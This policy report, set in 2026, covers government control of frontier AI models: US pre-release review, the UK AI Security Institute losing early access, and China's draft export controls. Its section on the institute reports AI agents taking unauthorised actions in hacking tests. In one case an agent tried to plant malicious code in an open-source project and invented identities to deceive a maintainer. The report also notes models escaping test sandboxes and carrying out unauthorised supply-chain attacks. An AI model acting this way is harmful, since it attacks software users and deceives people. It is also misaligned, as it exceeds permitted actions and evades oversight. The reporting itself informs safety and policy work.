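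By September, trusted-partner status was among the "hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it. By early December, there were no reports that the framework had been published. Companies are still releasing models, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is stronger than the model withdrawn in June, is on public sale. Outsiders can't tell how long the government examined it before release, or whether any company has had to wait longer than OpenAI did.

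### What early access is worth

For a company that simply writes a lot of software, a few weeks of early access is useful but not decisive. Suppose each new model raises programmers' output by a fraction g over the last one. If partners get it d days early and new models arrive every R days, then

average extra output = g × d ÷ R

Nobody has published an estimate of how much GPT-5.6 raises programmers' output over the previous model. METR's 1.8-fold figure for Fable 5 comes from a single task and covers a bigger step than one release. If the gain is 10%, a 13-day preview every 91 days raises a partner's average output by 1.4%. For a company paying 1,000 programmers $200,000 each, that is worth about $2.9 million a year. A 30-day preview would be worth about $6.6 million.

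Early access matters much more to companies whose product depends on the model. A security firm on the list can search its clients' programs with a tool that its competitors can't buy. A company that makes coding software can adapt its product during the preview and release the update on launch day, when an excluded competitor has only begun testing. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of Sol's output, which many start-ups can afford, but they couldn't use it during the preview unless they were on the list. Amazon also gained as a supplier, because approved customers could use GPT-5.6 through its Bedrock platform.

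People who maintain free software can't use the same model as the partners to look for flaws in their code or to check that a repair works. Many commercial products include that code, so a partner that finds a flaw may report it to them.

Publishers of open-weight models can't protect them with the kind of classifier that got Fable 5 back on sale, because users can strip out or retrain the safeguards. A small publisher also can't easily keep engineers in Washington for two weeks, or match the 700,000 hours of chip time (measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips) that OpenAI spent searching for ways around its own safeguards. If a publisher misjudges the secret threshold, it can't recall the model after release. The reported exemption would spare many of these developers a review, but they need to know where it ends, and the White House hasn't published that.

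### Time to patch

Early access for defenders works only if they can fix flaws faster than attackers can find them. Suppose a new model makes it easy to find 1,000 unknown flaws in common software, and the software's maintainers can fix 40 a day. After a 13-day preview, 480 flaws would remain when attackers got the model, and after a 25-day preview, none would. The true numbers are unknown, and a repair protects only the users who install it, but the example shows why a delay of a few weeks can help defenders more than it hurts everyone else.

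The benefit also depends on attackers having nothing as good in the meantime. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eight days after GPT-5.6 went on public sale, and CNBC reported that its general performance had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Fable. David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", objecting to American companies binding themselves to rules that other countries would not follow. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a commercial intelligence assessment, also warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. But Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at hacking that month, so defenders with those models had a head start. Sacks's objection is stronger for ordinary coding, where customers had a nearly equal substitute.

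A preview for 20 companies gives defenders only a small head start, because most of the people who repair software were not on the list. The order's mention of rural hospitals and community banks suggests that its drafters wanted wider access. A longer list would help more defenders but also give spies and careless employees more chances to leak access, a risk that worried officials when they objected to Anthropic's South Korean partner.

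There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and published hacking tests would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous. These risks don't justify hiding the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, the length of the partner stage or the procedure for challenging a refusal. Banks and defence contractors already work under published rules that refer to confidential assessments.

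Fear of hacking explains the screening of domestic firms better than hoarding does. Most American companies had to wait along with foreigners, and the government treated GPT-5.6 much as it had said it would treat any model at the level of Mythos. But the government did not exclude itself from early access. The NSA, which sets the threshold, also breaks into foreign computers, and during the 30-day review it may have a tool for finding flaws that nobody else outside the developer can use yet. The order calls for limits on how agencies use a model during that time, but the terms would be in the unpublished framework. Three days after signing the order, Trump separately directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

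### Who decides, and who can check

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and that governments will try to control such models, but worries about how that control builds up. At first officials have no legal power to stop a release, but companies comply because they fear something worse and increasingly share the alarm. Once the NSA sees each model first and has four weeks to consider it, officials can delay a release without banning it by raising concerns, taking longer over tests or responding slowly. As more of the evidence becomes classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to judge. Leicht also thinks a government with the strongest models and control over chips could use both to monitor and hold back everyone else, so the controls might never loosen.

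Events since June support the first part of this account more than the rest. OpenAI complied without a legal order, but the delay lasted 13 days and a civilian agency, CAISI, did the testing. Leicht sees CAISI's involvement as a good sign, because civilian agencies are easier for Congress and the public to oversee.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. Ropes & Gray (2026) had already warned clients in June that the voluntary steps could come to be expected of companies, and advised them to weigh the competitive effects before taking part.

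A defender of the order could reply that early access already favoured large firms before the government was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major customers in their own programmes. A public body could in principle choose more fairly, giving a water utility priority over a bank that spends more on AI. This is a good argument for government involvement only if people can see whom the government chose and why. A company excluded by Anthropic could at least complain in public that it favoured its customers and switch to another supplier, but a company excluded by the government has no other government to turn to.

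Conner worries about political favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one model while allowing another from a company in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both as hypothetical, but points to the administration's record of using federal power against its opponents, including its dispute with Anthropic. Conner argues that Congress should still allow temporary restrictions on models, provided the government discloses them, companies can challenge them in court and Congress can overturn them.

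Leicht would also move some of the expertise out of government. If independent evaluators can test models better than the NSA, officials lose their best argument for keeping the work secret. Leicht supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that provides for such evaluators, and would rather Congress passed an imperfect bill soon than wait for a better one. Laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power, and Leicht's example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

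## Claude Mythos 5.1 and Britain's AI Security Institute

Executive Order 14409 gives American agencies the first look at strong new models. Britain's AI Security Institute had already been testing American models before release, but no law requires companies to submit them. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first.

### Testing by invitation

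The British government set up the institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Its staff measure how well models can hack or help with dangerous chemistry and biology, look for ways around the models' safeguards, and publish many of the results.

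The institute can't do all of this as an ordinary customer. Fable 5's classifiers block hacking requests, so a test of the public version mostly measures the classifiers. To learn what the model could do if the classifiers failed, testers need a version without them, which only the developer can supply.

Testers also need the model early, while the developer can still change its safeguards before release. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with data on its classifiers and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. CyberScoop reported that British and American testers had found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

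### The April test of Mythos Preview

The institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

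A real attack chains many such steps together, so the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

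Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. At a 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one complete takeover.

The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no human defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but not that it could beat a well-defended one. In a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first.

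In its next round of tests, the AI Security Institute used a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three. The difference between three and six could be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. A single test can therefore go out of date before the developer releases anything new, so the institute needs continuing access.

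PoliticsHome described Britain as the only country besides the United States whose government is known to have direct access to Mythos, and the institute's report as the only independent assessment of the model.

### Mythos 5.1 goes out untested in Britain

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September alongside Fable 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as with version 5. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they thought were falling into line with the Trump administration.

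Anthropic did not explain its decision, and the Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. The department's spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before.

Astra is good evidence that American companies had not agreed to shut Britain out. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Any fear that a dangerous model might leak through British testers would have applied to Astra as much as to Mythos 5.1.

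Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos 5.1 to American organisations also does not fully explain why the institute did not test it. Ticong points out that the institute tested Mythos 5 even though that model was under a similar limit after a US government review.

An incident that summer suggests a safety reason, though neither side has cited it. In August the institute reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, as was its usual practice at the time.

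Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 that used the model, or 21%. If those 43 were among the institute's 122, only one of the other 79 runs was affected. After the incident Anthropic paused some external hacking tests and tightened its controls on the rest, so it may have been reluctant to send the institute the next Mythos model so soon. But it had just as much reason to worry about its own testing. On 9 September it published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

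### The White House request and its reversal

A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that Washington had done this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

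That policy would explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed that it does. It also fits the Astra test if American officials had finished with Astra before OpenAI gave it to the British institute. Such a rule would only delay British testing, but a British test that starts after the American one may not finish before release.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get these models either.

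The White House then reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the *Daily Telegraph*'s report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company leaders together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

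| Model | Release, 2026 | Did the institute test it before release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Unclear |

Mythos 5.2 was the first Mythos model released after the reversal, and so the first test of it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, by Anthropic's own findings, the model was better at detecting flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment.

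The stated reason for the September request was danger, and securing American systems before more people get a powerful hacking tool is a sensible precaution. But the official justified the rule by the companies' nationality, and the rule treated a foreign government's testers the same as ordinary foreign customers. It also covered Sol and Luna, not just the most dangerous models. Although this looks like hoarding, officials more likely applied a general preference for American control without asking what it would achieve in this case. Keeping a model from evaluators gains a country almost nothing. A few dozen testers running simulated attacks do not raise Britain's programming output, and Britain is an ally whose loss also hurts the United States.

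Preston Byrne, a lawyer arguing from the American side, thought Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. If officials adopted that view, access to models would become a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes.

### What outsiders stop learning

Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than its predecessor. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though the company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The institute had found Mythos 5 misbehaving in nine of its own 43 runs, so it was unusually well placed to check the improvement by repeating those runs on the new model, but without early access it could not do so before launch.

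On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on. A company has an obvious interest in not drawing attention to a result like this. Astra was already on sale when the institute published the finding, so the institute's early access does not guarantee that the public will be warned before a model's release.

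Outside testers also learn about their own mistakes. After the August incident, the institute stopped allowing routine internet access in its hacking tests, and on 1 October it described further security changes. On 23 October, it and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Cooperation on Mythos 5 therefore continued during the weeks when the institute could not test Mythos 5.1. The loss was mainly one of timing, but most of a safeguard's value depends on timing. Suppose testers need three weeks to find a serious bypass and the company needs one week to fix it. If testers get the model four weeks before launch, the company can fix the flaw before anyone outside sees it. If they get the model on launch day, attackers have the same four weeks to look for the flaw.

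That arithmetic applies less to Mythos than to Fable, because only approved organisations can use Mythos. But Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model and went on general sale the same day.

### Whether American testers are enough

An American official could fairly answer that the models are tested. The Commerce Department's testing centre examines them, METR has had staff inside Anthropic, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model) includes a METR report on its capabilities, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If one evaluation is competent, a second, identical one adds nothing. Every additional body with access to an unprotected model is another place from which it could leak, and the institute's own tests had just spilled onto the open internet.

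This argument depends on the American testers being strong, independent and willing to share. The Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is weak on all three. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it was tiny, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more capacity overall and called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent".

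The White House has also been increasing its oversight of the centre. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office also asked companies to hold models back from Britain. If both reports are right, his office has influence over the American tests and over whether anyone else can check them.

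METR is more independent, but it specialises in how well models do software and research work, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in its October assessment. METR also has no duty to tell the British government what it learns.

Two teams also find more flaws than one if they work differently. If American testers caught 60% of the serious flaws in a model, and British testers independently caught 60%, together they would catch 84%. If both ran the same tests, the second team would add almost nothing. The institute's simulated networks, and its discovery that Mythos 5 would deceive a real maintainer unprompted, suggest that it does add something. The case for a second evaluator is therefore good, though the evaluator does not have to be British, and the case would be weaker if the American centre resumed publishing.

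### Europe's slower access

The European Union had less access to lose. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, interprets this partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations that Anthropic had largely left out of the programme. On 9 June Anthropic began offering the programme's members an upgrade to Mythos 5, and three days later the Commerce Department's order barred all foreigners from it.

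ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. European defenders were studying Mythos 5 three months after American defenders had first used it.

On paper, the EU has stronger powers than Britain. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and bring in independent experts. The conditions for using these powers are public, while the American review uses a classified threshold. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and wants testing to be mandatory.

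However, legal powers do not guarantee early access. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open up to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. The Act applies to models offered in Europe, where Mythos 5.1 was not on sale, and a company that sells a model only to American organisations can probably avoid it. The British institute got earlier access than ENISA partly because it had no power to punish anyone.

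The idea of giving allies access as trusted partners came up at the G7 summit in Évian, France, that June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would have extended to foreign governments and firms a status the executive order had created for domestic use. RUSI says that European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other company heads there but did not discuss the order against Anthropic, and that the meeting was inconclusive. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 eleven weeks later, only American organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners, but the conditions for allies to qualify had still not been published.

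### What allies have announced and what they have built

Several allies responded with plans for sovereign models, which a country could run without foreign permission. According to RUSI, the European Commission announced a package on technological sovereignty that includes support for European open-source tools and a proposed law to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

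These are only announcements so far. The European law is a proposal that the Parliament and member governments still have to pass, and the British group had reached only the design stage. A training run of 10^26 calculations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That is 70 million chip-hours, or about $210 million if each costs $3. The figure leaves out staff, failed runs and earlier experiments, and the group would have to spend it again for each new generation. A sovereign programme without money on this scale may produce a useful model but is unlikely to produce a frontier one.

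Other regions already have working models of their own, such as SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Gulf, but none competes with Mythos or Astra, and RUSI doubts that full independence is practical. Some sovereign projects also start from Chinese work. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, which is the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Downloads measure interest rather than spending, and Qwen was popular before Washington cut off anyone's access. Still, Qwen has a clear appeal because neither Beijing nor Washington can take the model away once Singapore has the file.

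Because Kimi K3's weights are open, the British testers who examined it in July did not need Moonshot's consent to keep using it. If American companies deny foreign governments access to their models, those governments will know more about the hacking capabilities of Chinese models than of American ones, and their advice to hospitals and banks will reflect that.

Britain's most concrete result so far came from existing models. In October Narayan set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, and said frontier AI had found over 1,000 potential weaknesses in two trial projects. Britain does not control a frontier model, so this work depends on continued access to other countries' models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, expects that access to narrow as Washington comes to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride called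 any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

The government has turned to diplomacy instead. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

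The part on independent checks matters most to the institute. If the United States accepted it, a White House office that wanted to keep models from foreign testers would have to break a public commitment, which it did not have to do in September. But the compact is still only a proposal, and an agreement on principles alone would not oblige a company to hand over a model. The promises that Britain relied on before 1946 were more specific, and Congress overrode them. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. Until the principles are agreed or the law is passed, the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill and on the US government not changing its position again.

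## China's draft export controls on AI technologies

In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would give officials more say over how its AI technology goes abroad. British testers could examine Kimi K3 without Moonshot's consent because its weights were public. Foreigners will get the next such model only if the Chinese government lets a company publish it.

### What the draft covers

China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published the draft with the science ministry on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The public could comment until 15 November, and the list was still a draft in early December.

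A registration requirement began immediately and applies until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they must also register deals already under way.

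Two items deal with the hacking side of coding. The draft prohibits exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Others set performance thresholds that a good coding agent could meet. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a commentary from the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, lists them. An agent's technology is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

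- It can break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on each step.
- It can run at least 60 agents together, with 85% consistency and in no more than twice the time one agent takes.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

The planning test is less demanding than it looks and would probably cover most serious coding agents. An agent that succeeds at exactly 90% of its steps and never retries finishes a 20-step job only 12% of the time (0.9^20), and a useful coding agent has to do better than that. 荣 expects the test to affect the office and programming agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if those companies transfer the technology abroad.

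The draft restricts the models themselves if they were trained with at least 10^26 calculations, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable. The 10^26 figure matches the Biden administration's abandoned control on model weights, but the ranking test also covers top models trained with less computation. The draft also restricts some chip designs and technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips.

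The draft covers much less of the trade in coding agents than these thresholds suggest, because the controls apply only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained this condition in an official interview on the state news agency's site (新华网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). It would matter, for example, if a bank in Singapore wanted a Chinese coding agent built on a restricted model.

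| How the bank gets it | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading a new model when the company publishes it | Automatic licence for the company |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
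| By installing an unpublished model on the bank's own servers | Ordinary licence |

The third row matters most to users of open-weight models. The exemption covers what is already public, but publishing a new restricted model would count as an export, and companies would have to apply for a licence first. Officials promise to approve applications almost immediately, so the draft shouldn't slow releases now, but the government could later hold back a model by ending automatic approval. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the limit but already public, while its successor would need the automatic licence.

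### Why restrict technology that companies give away

Chinese president Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference. Free weights have also won Chinese companies users they could not easily have won with closed models, including governments that fear an American cutoff. A broad ban on open releases would give up this advantage. Officials did consider harsher measures, however. In July they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

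The October draft is milder than those discussions. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes another idea from the summer, which was to stop foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The draft instead offers an automatic licence for having chips made abroad. The ministry says it listened to major companies, which had a strong interest in keeping their foreign customers and chip suppliers.

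The draft allows finished models to be exported fairly freely and puts its strongest controls on the means of developing new ones. This is possible because a company can publish a model's weights without sharing the training data, the code or its staff's knowledge of why earlier attempts failed. The approach preserves most of the influence that China gains from open models. In the terms of the opening section, it keeps C, the cost in sales and goodwill, low.

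The gain from hoarding the models would also be low, at least against the United States. American companies already have stronger models, so m, the time until the rival finds a substitute, is close to zero. Agent engineering is a better candidate for controls, since American companies have been willing to pay for it.

Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese start-up, attracted wide attention in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. 荣 says the case played an important part in bringing about the new controls. The registration rule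 closely fits the case, because a company that passes into foreign control must now report the technology it takes along.

### Misuse, leverage or keeping methods at home

The ministry's first stated reason is misuse. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Although this harm is specific, the outright export ban applies to friendly and hostile buyers alike. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing about AI-driven cyberattacks but also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

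Concern about misuse explains the rest of the list less well. If officials mainly feared what foreigners might do with a strong coding model, they would worry about API access and even more about free downloads, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model. But the draft does not restrict API access, and it makes new downloads easy to approve. Its strictest controls apply to private copies of unpublished models, even when the customer is a bank with little reason to attack anyone. There is a reasonable safety argument for treating API access more gently, because the provider can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser, but no similar argument works for open weights.

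The rest of the draft also suggests a commercial motive. It includes methods for making high-grade silicon and solar cells, which the ministry justifies by their use in spacecraft and defence. China's catalogue has protected industrial leads before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the previous version as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), and interprets the battery technologies added in July 2025 as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in them. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explain the new additions similarly, saying that China used to depend on imported technology, now exports its own as well, and should prevent its core technologies from leaving the country.

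Officials have promised further help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. They made this offer with no mention of how secure those members are, which suggests that this part of the policy is meant more to gain influence than to reduce danger.

The aim of keeping methods in China therefore best explains most of the AI items, though preventing misuse is a real reason for the two on hacking. However, the draft would do little to keep people in China, because an engineer who emigrates without any files or patents fits none of the registration cases in the announcement. New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, partly address this gap. According to 荣, they control where AI companies locate and who owns them, while the catalogue defines which technologies count as national assets. An export list also doesn't affect what programmers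 use within China. They lack the best American coding tools mainly because of the American companies' bans and China's own blocking of foreign services.

The draft may also be useful in bargaining. 荣 calls the list both a bottom line and a bargaining chip for China in international negotiations on AI governance. The government can easily make concessions on a draft because it can soften the text without repealing anything. But the registration rule is already in force, and officials had been working on the controls for at least three months, which suggests the draft is not purely a bluff.

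### Whether Beijing was answering Washington

The ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine, denied that it was aimed at any country and pointed out that the catalogue had changed repeatedly since 2001. The spokesperson added that all major economies now control such technologies and that China had drawn on international practice, which comes close to citing the American example.

China has drawn on American export law before. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* describes an earlier Chinese rule covering foreign-made goods that contain Chinese components or rely on Chinese technology, and argues that similar American rules clearly inspired it. China has also responded quickly to particular American measures. In *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the Chinese trade scholar Cui describes how the US Commerce Department extended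 its blacklist on 29 September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and the Chinese ministry announced new measures on 9 October.

The sequence in 2026 is slower and less neat.

| 2026 | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | | Blocks Meta's purchase of Manus |
| June | Bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| July | Accuses Moonshot of distillation and threatens sanctions | Brings in outbound-investment rules and consults companies on AI export controls |
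| October | | Publishes the draft (16th) and objects to sanctions on its AI companies (21st) |
| November | Restricts rented chips (19th) | Closes comments on the draft (15th) |

The Manus decision came two months before the order against Anthropic. A policy briefing, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, treats the decision as a signal that Beijing already regarded agents as strategically sensitive. News of the ministry's consultations appeared on 21 July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), nearly three months before the draft, which is a long gap if the draft was a retaliation. The American chip-rental rule came a month after the draft, so it can't have provoked it.

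American pressure still probably made the controls easier to justify. The July consultations came about five weeks after the order against Fable 5, and the Chinese commentary discusses the draft in the context of tightening American chip policy. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the ministry's objection five days after the draft, so the two governments were quarrelling about AI that month. The evidence fits better with a policy that Manus prompted and the rivalry sped up than with a reply to any one American act.

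China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) summarised a report in *The National* in which Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate. The chip rule followed within five weeks, but it is poor evidence of retaliation because the House had passed a bill to close the same gap in January.

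### The talks that continued

Xi visited the United States less than a month before the draft. Axios reported that Washington announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. China Money Network adds that the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. In the interview that accompanied the October draft, the Chinese ministry also said it favoured working with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control.

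Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November but put little in writing. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's written account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

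Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but the other side can easily deny a promise that only one side has described. Neither government has said what would count as a human taking part, so an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute might qualify. The older understanding that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons is firmer, because both governments included it in their own accounts of Xi's meeting with Joe Biden in November 2024, but it is also a statement of intent with no means of checking it.

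Restrictions have not so far stopped the two governments from talking. They set up the September dialogue after a summer of American accusations against Moonshot, and the presidents met in Shenzhen while China's draft was pending and the chip rule was being introduced. The Trump administration also delayed blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing. Talks might have gone further without the restrictions, but there is no way to know. The two governments agreed only on subjects that did not require either side to give up a model, a method or a chip.

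An incident channel can work under almost any export rules, because a warning that an agent has escaped its test environment contains no controlled technology. Joint testing is harder, because American testers who wanted to run an unpublished Chinese model on their own machines would need a licence from the ministry, and Chinese testers would face American controls and the companies' bans. Under the exemption for APIs, however, a Chinese laboratory could let foreign testers query a restricted model on its own servers without an export licence. Washington has been less accommodating with its own models. In the month it announced the dialogue with China, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's testers until its own officials had finished with them.

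## Chips for Peace and the pacing proposals

A country that leads in AI can make the technology safer by offering access only to countries that adopt safety rules. It can also give up part of its lead by developing new models more slowly and using the time to improve safeguards. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law and AI, proposed trading access for safety rules. In 2026 staff and executives at the leading AI companies called for ways to slow AI development.

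### Access as a reward

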